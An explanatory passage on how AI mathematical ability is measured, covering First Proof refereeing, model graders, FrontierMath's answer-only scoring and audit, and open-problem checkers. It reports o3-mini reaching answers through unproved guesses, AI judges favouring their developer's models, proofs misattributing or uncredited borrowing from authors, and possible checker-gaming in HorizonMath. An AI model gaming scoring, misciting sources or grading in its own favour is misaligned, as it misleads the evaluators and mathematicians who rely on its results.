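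OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that, after hearing from experts, the company believed at least five of its proofs were right. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also had trouble telling how much of the work the AI had done without human help.

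#### The second round

For the next round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. Mathematicians supplied ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and an expert checked each proof. The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several public models and dropped two that followed too easily from published work.

Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were university harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One system lost an answer to a technical failure, which left 39 proofs to grade.

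The grading was double-blind, and the editors gave the proofs animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. In June, thirty experts met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each proof and recommended one of four verdicts:

- essentially flawless
- minor revisions
- major revisions
- reject

Only the first two counted as a pass. If a proof had a mathematical gap, the referees had to ask whether they would trust a knowledgeable colleague to repair it without checking the repair. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof passed however poor its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one verdict per proof:

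| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. Momus's developers reported technical faults that corrupted part of its run. ProofCouncil solved a problem about a randomly changing system in a new way that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in geometry.

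The AI systems tended to write out routine steps at length and hurry over the hard ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the geometry problem attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the theorem was not in that paper and was essentially the statement to be proved. On another problem, several proofs followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, without giving him proper credit, and even used the same labels as his argument. A journal would probably have rejected these proofs immediately, but they passed because the mathematics was right.

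#### Where the referees differed

Some disagreements were mild, as when one referee thought ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem needed minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless. Others were about how hard a gap would be to fill. ProofCouncil's proof for the eighth problem relied on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. After spending a lot of time on the claim, the referees concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the proof.

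*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later turned the referee reports into a research-level successor to ProcessBench. It left out one system whose proofs were full of errors. Of the other 29 proofs, it kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed, which gives an idea of how common disagreement was. Three of the 16 were correct and 13 contained errors. A model has to find the 24 distinct errors that the referees reported.

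Referees who agree about the mathematics can still reach different verdicts, because the categories require them to judge how serious a gap is. These judgements affect the headline result. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the number of problems solved at "six to seven" because some answers were so close to the pass mark.

#### The cost of grading

Running all four systems cost about $9,100. The organisers gave each referee "modest research funding", but time was scarcer than money. Thirty experts working for two days amounts to 60 days of work, or about a day and a half per proof, not counting the work of writing the problems and checking the human solutions. The refereeing was still fast by academic standards, since journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI-written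 proofs was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper introducing the formal-proof benchmark of that name, Adamczewski and Bloom object that human grading is subjective and must be repeated for every new system. They concede that it gives more nuanced verdicts and can cover problems that are hard to formalize. It can also give credit for a good idea with a small gap, which Lean would reject.

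#### The third round

In October the organisers repeated the exercise with ten new problems and five systems. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Wrong answers now lost points, so a system that could not solve a problem scored higher by submitting nothing. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved seven. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, but the one entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none. The solutions were weaker in writing and attribution than in correctness. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's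 solutions a negative average score for exposition.

Part of the rise from seven problems to ten surely reflects progress, but the problems and the scoring had both changed. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate. It also notes that a "correct" proof in the third round could still contain minor errors that were easy to fix.

### Can a model do the grading?

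If a model could grade proofs as well as an expert, most of the cost would disappear. In 2025 the results were poor. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking, then had them grade the USAMO proofs. These are some of the average totals, out of 42:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
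|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |

The AI judges regularly gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. o3-mini ranked QwQ first of the eleven models, although human graders had given it almost no points. The best judge, o4-mini, gave scores much closer to the human graders' scores but favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

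Newer models soon did better. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues use the second figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Two graders agree on a yes-or-no verdict if both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, then:

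(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 also erred on about 5% of proofs. But this calculation requires graders' errors to be independent, and they probably aren't. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that one reader overlooks is probably easy for another to miss. The true error rates of both people and models could therefore be higher. Also, about 84% of the problems were at high-school level, where graders can check everything without consulting the literature.

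Models are significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in other models' proofs, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which reviews the corpus. This is one reason to use a jury of different models, as MathArena did for the 2026 olympiad.

The evidence on harder material is more mixed. In *GTBench* (2026), experts and a model judge graded proofs in graduate-level graph theory, the study of networks. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Two of the experts reached 0.77 on one set of answers but only 0.48 on another. The judge's agreement with individual experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, broadly similar to the agreement between those two experts. The researchers suspect that the judge misses subtle mistakes in definitions, especially in long proofs.

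In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated how flawed proofs were in papers that their authors had withdrawn from ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers had found a flaw in some of the proofs and described others as correct. Given one of each, the model rated the flawed proof as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to help an expert decide what to read first, but not to certify a proof. Expert readers still have plenty of work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, besides the three papers OpenAI withdrew in October 2026, another 14 needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics.

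Model judges can also be too strict. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same mark for solution quality 87% of the time. The model matched the graduates 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63%. It often found real mistakes but took off more marks for them than the assistants did, and it also penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. How much detail a proof needs depends on its readers, so a judge that doesn't know what they expect can misjudge a proof even if it follows every line.

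The voting rule helps control which kind of error a panel of AI judges makes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote makes acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote lets more correct proofs through. The best cheap open-weight judges also agreed with the reference pass-or-fail grades as closely as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost. Benchmark designers can therefore afford many judgments of each proof, though more votes won't help with an error that all the judges miss.

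### Between prose and Lean

A benchmark can avoid the need for judges without making models learn a language as large as Lean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete proofs. Most of the proofs are in a formal language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A typical rule is that r follows from "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r".

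A program checks each proof. Strict formal checkers can reject a sound argument over a misplaced symbol, but this program tolerates small slips in notation, as a human grader might. It reports the first real error in the reasoning, as models had to do in ProcessBench.

Models can score far lower on proof writing than on final-answer tests. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the AIME, a final-answer qualifying contest for the USAMO. It scored 6% on one of ProofGrid's harder proof-writing tasks, compared with 22% for o3. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often make a faulty inference in the middle of a proof but reject the same inference when it is presented on its own.

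The simple language also limits what ProofGrid can test. It covers propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", along with simple equations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose abstract problems so that models could not rely on remembered mathematics. But research proofs need numbers, shapes, functions and a large body of earlier results, and none of First Proof's problems could be stated in ProofGrid's language.

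## What do FrontierMath's original problems measure?

Grading 39 proofs for First Proof took thirty experts two days. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, needs far less expert time per run because its original problems require only an answer, usually a number, rather than a proof. By October 2025, Epoch had results from 127 runs of up to 290 problems each, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). At First Proof's rate of a day and a half of expert work per proof, grading a proof for every problem in every run could have taken up to 55,000 days of expert work.

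*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) gives two reasons for building a benchmark out of mathematics. First, mathematics requires long chains of exact reasoning, in which each step depends on the ones before. Second, a computer can check the results, whereas other fields often need subjective judgement or expensive tests.

Both points are true of mathematics, but FrontierMath's scoring program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of good reasoning, and the strength of that evidence depends on how else a model could have found the answers.

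### The problems and the scoring

More than 60 mathematicians helped develop FrontierMath, which originally had 350 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research-level. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private to prevent contamination.

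In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the harder problems and called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term only an expert in the area could solve them, or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the testing procedure, which works as follows:

1. A mathematician writes an original, unpublished problem with a definite answer, and other experts review it.
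2. The model receives the problem and a tool for running Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds. It can try as many ideas as fit into a million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. After 660,000 it has to submit an answer.
3. The model submits a Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and returns the answer. The function may also run for up to 30 seconds, on ordinary hardware.
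4. A script compares the returned value with the stored answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero.

The answer is often a whole number, but it can also be a matrix or an exact algebraic expression. Epoch instructs the model to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

### Right answers without proofs

Epoch requires its problems to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hasn't done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. This is why many answers are very large numbers or complicated expressions. Blind guessing scores about 0% even over many attempts, but the rule is less effective against educated guesses.

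If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. The greatest possible number of regions is 1 for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, 8 for four and 16 for five. For six points it is 31, although the doubling pattern suggests 32.

Another solver writes down the differences between neighbouring numbers, then the differences between those, and so on until only one number is left. Assuming that this last number repeats, the solver works back up to the top row:

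```
1   2   4   8   16   31
  1   2   4   8   15
    1   2   4   7
      1   2   3
        1   1
```

The last number in each row is a prediction. This is the same as fitting a fourth-degree polynomial to the five known values, and it predicts 31 regions, which is correct. But neither solver has proved anything. Any five values fit some polynomial of degree four or lower, whatever the true rule is, so the second solver had no better reason to guess 31 than the first had to guess 32.

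A proof has to explain where the regions come from. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the circle. Each pair of points gives one line, and each set of four points gives one crossing, as long as no three lines cross at the same place. So the greatest number of regions is 1, plus the number of pairs, plus the number of sets of four. For six points that makes 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

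A FrontierMath-style version of the problem might use 100 points. A model could then submit this function, in which `comb(100, 2)` counts the pairs and `comb(100, 4)` counts the sets of four:

```
def answer():
    from math import comb
    return 1 + comb(100, 2) + comb(100, 4)
```

It returns 3,926,176. Nobody would guess that number, but the solver who fitted a polynomial to five values would also get it, and would earn the same point as the solver with the proof. Epoch's reviewers also look for shortcuts like this one, but they can exclude only the ones they think of.

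### How o3-mini found its answers

In 2025 Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, to solve FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had run the model and supplied its full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Thirteen of the attempts reached a correct answer.

Epoch uses the word "cheesing" for getting an answer without all the reasoning that the problem's author intended. More than half of the correct attempts involved no cheesing, but a substantial minority did. In one of these, the model arrived informally at a correct conjecture, did "not even attempt to prove that conjecture", in the reviewer's words, and applied it to get the right answer. One of the mathematicians called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that looks for low-effort experiments to help it understand a problem.

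The reviewers agreed that o3-mini knew a great deal of mathematics. They gave about two-thirds of its attempts at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. They thought less of its creativity. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can drop plenty of names but hasn't absorbed the material. Another found that it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after using them up.

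About 75% of the attempts contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Of the 29 answers, 13 were correct, so at least five or six correct answers must have come from reasoning that contained a hallucination. A referee grading those attempts as proofs might have failed some of them.

The scoring can also give zero to a nearly complete solution. On a problem about partitions, the ways of splitting a whole number into a sum, the model scored zero because it didn't take the one remaining step, adding up a series of values it could already compute. Such near misses made up only around 18% of the wrong answers.

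This was a small sample from a model that is now far out of date, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Cheesing may be more or less common in newer models, but it still earns full marks because the scoring rule has not changed.

### Which abilities the format favours

FrontierMath rewards skill at computation because models can run programs as they work. Our World in Data notes that the scores reflect mathematical ability with computing tools, not just with pen and paper. Jay Pantone, who studies counting problems, contributed two Tier 4 problems that OpenAI models solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that he accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

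The format also rewards knowledge of existing theorems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* acknowledges that AI systems know far more mathematics than any one person. This knowledge gives them a large advantage on a test that ranges from number theory to differential geometry, even though Epoch mainly wanted to test reasoning.

Searching the literature can also help. Epoch AI considers web search fair because the problems themselves are not online (*FrontierMath Tier 4*). In the October 2025 comparison, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had, and Epoch AI thought web search was the likely reason. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. It seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Finding such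 a preprint is a useful research skill, but it differs from the reasoning the author meant to test.

Educated guessing is the third ability the format rewards, though it can also lead to wrong answers. The mathematician who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thinks models fail because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt the proof in his own research, and found that the truth was more subtle. A final-answer problem can therefore expose a missing proof, but only when the natural guess is wrong.

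The most obvious omission is proof writing. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a model's solution to his problem generally favourably but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. The model still got full marks. In early 2025, models could be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool but, as far as the post's author knew, could not solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Models have since become very good at olympiad proofs, but FrontierMath scores alone could not have shown this.

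FrontierMath also leaves out work that has no definite result to check against an answer key. Building a theory, for example, often depends on finding good definitions, and an answer key can't show whether a definition is good. The model also doesn't have to choose a question, because the problem's author has already found one that is worth asking and has a known answer. Researchers usually start without knowing whether their question is worth asking or can be answered.

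Still, the scores do not reflect shortcuts alone. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on geometry and topology, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and owns them. A pilot had been funded by the investor Nat Friedman.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch's agreement with OpenAI lets Epoch test any model on the problems and publish the results, but Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

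The public learned of this in stages. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know the details.

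OpenAI had said that o3 scored 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that o3 scored lower in Epoch's own results, published in April 2025. o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 11% in Epoch's test. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some innocent explanations: OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290.

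Epoch responded to the criticism by saying that a benchmark of this size needs substantial funding and that it had approached several possible funders. It conceded that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent", since the agreement had always allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future projects, and it arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI.

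These withheld problems make it possible to look for signs that OpenAI's models benefit from its access. If they do, they should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI and an earlier Epoch report on GPT-5.2 Pro give these results:

| Model | Tier | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
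| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI's models did better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, for which OpenAI has seen neither the statements nor the solutions, than on the other Tier 4 problems. On Tiers 1–3 the result was the reverse, but that comparison is less informative because OpenAI has the statements of all those problems. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant, and the withheld problems may be easier or harder than the others. Anthropic's result is more convincing evidence that a very high score doesn't require OpenAI's access, because its model Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 although Anthropic has no access to the private problems.

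### The 2026 audit

Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that second reviews of a random sample of problems found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate they considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Epoch later gave its original estimate as 7%, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

More errors came to light in January 2026. The grader for one Tier 4 problem had rejected correct solutions from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the statement of another was wrong. Epoch AI also found a mistake in one of the public problems. Several models had given the correct answer to the problem as written, 281,718,171,540, but the author had intended a different answer.

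The guessproof rule can also help catch errors in the benchmark. Several models are unlikely to give the same twelve-digit number by chance, so when they give the same "wrong" answer, the problem or its answer key is worth rechecking.

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had gone through them, the total was higher still. On June 12 Epoch released version 2 of the benchmark, with these changes:

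| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, more than eight times the rate in the first estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical". Epoch had earlier described two main kinds of error: fatal ambiguities in the problem statements, and mistakes in the answer key or checking script. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the commentator abvx, lists lost signs, answers that were off by one, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It also says that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. The post gives no source for these claims, but its list fits Epoch's description.

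Expert reviewers probably missed so many errors because solving a problem from scratch can take a specialist days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead can easily repeat the author's mistake. The problems were also private, so few outsiders could spot errors.

Small errors do unusual harm when only the final answer is graded. A referee who finds a wrong sign in an otherwise good proof can ask for a minor revision, but a wrong sign in an answer key means that every correct answer is marked wrong.

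Scores rose for all models in version 2, while the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score in much the same way. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives 17% for GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on the old Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page gives 32% on the new one. Removing seven problems doesn't explain most of this rise. GPT-5.2 had solved 8 of the 48 private problems, and 8 of the remaining 41 would be only 20%. The rest of the rise must come mainly from the corrected problems or from differences between the runs.

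The audit also casts doubt on an earlier estimate of how many of the problems AI could solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI counted every problem in Tiers 1–3 that any model had ever solved and got 165 out of 290, or 57%. Extra attempts were adding fewer and fewer solutions. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on an average run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the last 16 runs added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch estimated that the models of the time would together solve no more than 70%, however many attempts they made. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models. The true error rate in those tiers was about 43%, so errors in the benchmark probably explain at least part of the apparent limit.

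### Scores on the two versions

The table shows the best scores over time, with some gaps. Scores on versions 1 and 2 are not directly comparable, because the increase partly reflects better answer keys as well as better models.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | 1 | under 2% | – |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | about 20% | – |
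| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 | 29% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | – | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | – | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | – | 98% |
| December 2026 | Best score on Epoch's site | 2 | – | 100% |

The o4-mini figure comes from Scientific American and the GPT-6 Astra figure from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The other figures are Epoch's. According to AgentWiki, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates several AI agents, scored 48% on the old Tier 4, which may have been the highest score on that tier.

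Even within version 1, the test conditions changed. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out. When Epoch had tried this with GPT-5, the model's score went from 25% to 29%. Technical failures could also lower scores. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong answers.

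Small differences in Tier 4 scores mean little because version 2 has only 41 private problems at that level. Each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra's 98% means it missed one.

The 100% score means that a model has matched all 41 stored answers. It is also good evidence that the corrected answers are right, since a model that had not seen the key would be very unlikely to reach the same wrong number as the problem's author. But once a model has a perfect score, the test can no longer show which of the best models is better, or how much further they could go. Epoch now also has two benchmarks of problems that were unsolved when it chose them, FrontierMath: Open Problems and the one introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These problems had no stored answers to compare with a model's.

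## How are answers to unsolved problems checked?

An answer key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem, so a benchmark that uses one tests only what people already know how to do and is open to contamination. Unsolved problems avoid both difficulties, because a model that solves one has produced new mathematics, but the benchmark's makers then need another way to recognise a correct solution.

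Benchmark designers have two ways to check answers to unsolved problems. One is to choose problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a polynomial or a grid of numbers, and write a program that tests whether a submitted object has the required properties. The other is to state a conjecture in Lean and accept only a formal proof or disproof.

AI companies publicise the open problems that their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many others the models tried. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A fixed list of problems provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator", a known total to compare the successes with.

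### A polynomial that is easy to check

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch's benchmark of problems with concrete solutions. One of its first entries required a polynomial with a particular set of symmetries. A smaller example is x⁴ − 5x² + 6, whose roots (the values of x that make it zero) are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. If you swap √2 with −√2, every equation with rational coefficients that held among the roots still holds. If you swap √2 with √3, some equations fail, such as (√2)² = 2, because (√3)² is 3. Only 4 of the 24 ways to rearrange the roots keep every equation true. These are the polynomial's symmetries, and together they form its Galois group.

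The inverse Galois problem is to find a polynomial that matches a given group. The Mathieu group M23 consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 26 sextillion ways to rearrange 23 objects. It is one of the 26 sporadic groups, basic building blocks of finite symmetry that belong to no regular family. Between 1984 and 1989, researchers solved the problem for all of these groups except M23, according to *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

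The task in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* was to find a degree-23 polynomial with Galois group M23 and whole-number coefficients of fewer than 100 digits. Epoch's staff estimated that 5 to 10 mathematicians had seriously attempted it, and that an expert might need another 3 to 12 months.

A wrong polynomial is easy to expose. A checker picks a prime, replaces each coefficient by its remainder on division by that prime, and factors the polynomial in this reduced arithmetic. For almost every prime, the degrees of the factors match how some member of the Galois group rearranges the roots. With the prime 7, for example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 splits into two factors of degree 1 and one of degree 2, which matches the rearrangement that swaps √3 with −√3 and leaves the other two roots alone.

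The factors of a polynomial of degree 23 can have 1,255 patterns of degrees, but only 12 are possible for M23. An ordinary polynomial will usually produce an impossible pattern within the first few primes. One that produces only possible patterns for thousands of primes, in the right proportions, is almost certainly correct, and algebra software can then determine exactly whether it is.

In August 2026 Huang and colleagues published a polynomial that works. To find it, they needed an unexpected discovery about the structure behind the problem and a numerical algorithm other mathematicians had developed, but others can check the polynomial without using either.

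### From exact checks to strong evidence

Some of Epoch's checking programs give weaker guarantees. If a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction and a blind search would take too long. Success on these numbers is strong evidence of a general solution, as Besiroglu and colleagues explain, but it isn't proof, because the algorithm could still fail on an untested number.

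HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, uses programs of three kinds. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe them:

- For a new construction, the program checks every required property.
- For a record, such as the densest known packing of some shape, it checks whether the submission beats the best published result.
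- For an exact formula, it compares the formula's value with a reference value, to as many as 20 digits.

Most of the problems are of the third type. One requires an exact formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. A model could cheat by typing in a long decimal or by having its code compute the integral numerically. To prevent this, the prompt gives only the first few digits, and a model judge checks each submission for forbidden operations.

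The other two checks are conclusive, but matching digits can mislead. Rounded to 20 digits, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,744, but its true value falls short of that whole number by less than a trillionth. Wang and colleagues therefore treat an accepted formula as a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it.

Most leading models score under 10% on HorizonMath. The benchmark includes some solved problems for calibration, so a model can score above zero without discovering anything. But GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three results that settled an open question or improved on the best published answer.

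### Which problems fit

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the need for a checking program biases the choice of problems. The problems have "a constructive bent", meaning they require objects or algorithms, and they lean towards combinatorics and number theory. When Epoch released the 14-problem pilot in January 2026, Besiroglu and colleagues said these were the fields where Epoch had found the most suitable problems. They also warned that the problems might not require theory building, and that AI might be unusually good at the kind of mathematics a program can check.

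The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, could not appear on the benchmark as a statement either to prove or to disprove. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Dan Romik notes that disproving it would suit the format, since a program could check a zero that is off the line. A proof would not suit the format, because it has to cover infinitely many zeros. However, Epoch also leaves out problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, and it gives finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

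Another drawback of the format is that a program can confirm that an object works but cannot confirm that no such object exists. If the object doesn't exist, or is too large for the program to handle, no model can solve the problem. Epoch added up rough guesses about each problem and estimated that 10–40% of its problems have no acceptable solution. The risk varies a lot between problems. Epoch put the chance that a solution existed at 95–99% for M23, but it dropped a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients after losing confidence that any counterexample was small enough to check.

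This makes failures hard to interpret, much more so than successes. If models leave ten problems unsolved for years, some may be too hard and others impossible, and nobody will know which are which.

### When the checking program is unreliable

Nobody can test a checking program on a correct solution to an unsolved problem, so Epoch tests its programs on similar problems with known solutions. For M23, it used M22, a related group with well-known polynomials. But a program that works on the easier case may still wrongly reject an unfamiliar kind of solution to the harder one.

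When Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026, it removed two because their programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", so correct answers could have been rejected. One problem was to find a surface with a very large number of singularities (points where it is not smooth). A month earlier, Epoch had found that the program for this problem could not yet handle one of the permitted methods.

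The other problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether any given knot has unknotting number one, meaning that you can untie it by letting the string pass through itself once. The pilot had presented this problem as a potential breakthrough, so the most important problems may not be the ones that programs check well.

The programs could also accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem. Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, expects that some of them may test something weaker than the intended problem, or have a flaw that a model can find. Epoch therefore waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the benchmark's main chart.

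### What AI has solved so far

The first Open Problem solved by AI concerned hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch had rated the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest tier. In July, Epoch removed the problem because it decided that the problem did not meet even that standard.

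Later successes involved harder problems. In July David Turturean, using mainly GPT-5.6 Pro, solved one about the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers, which Epoch rated a "solid result". In August an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of pluses and minuses in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

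```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

Order 668 was the smallest open case. A program can check a candidate very quickly by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill in the grid.

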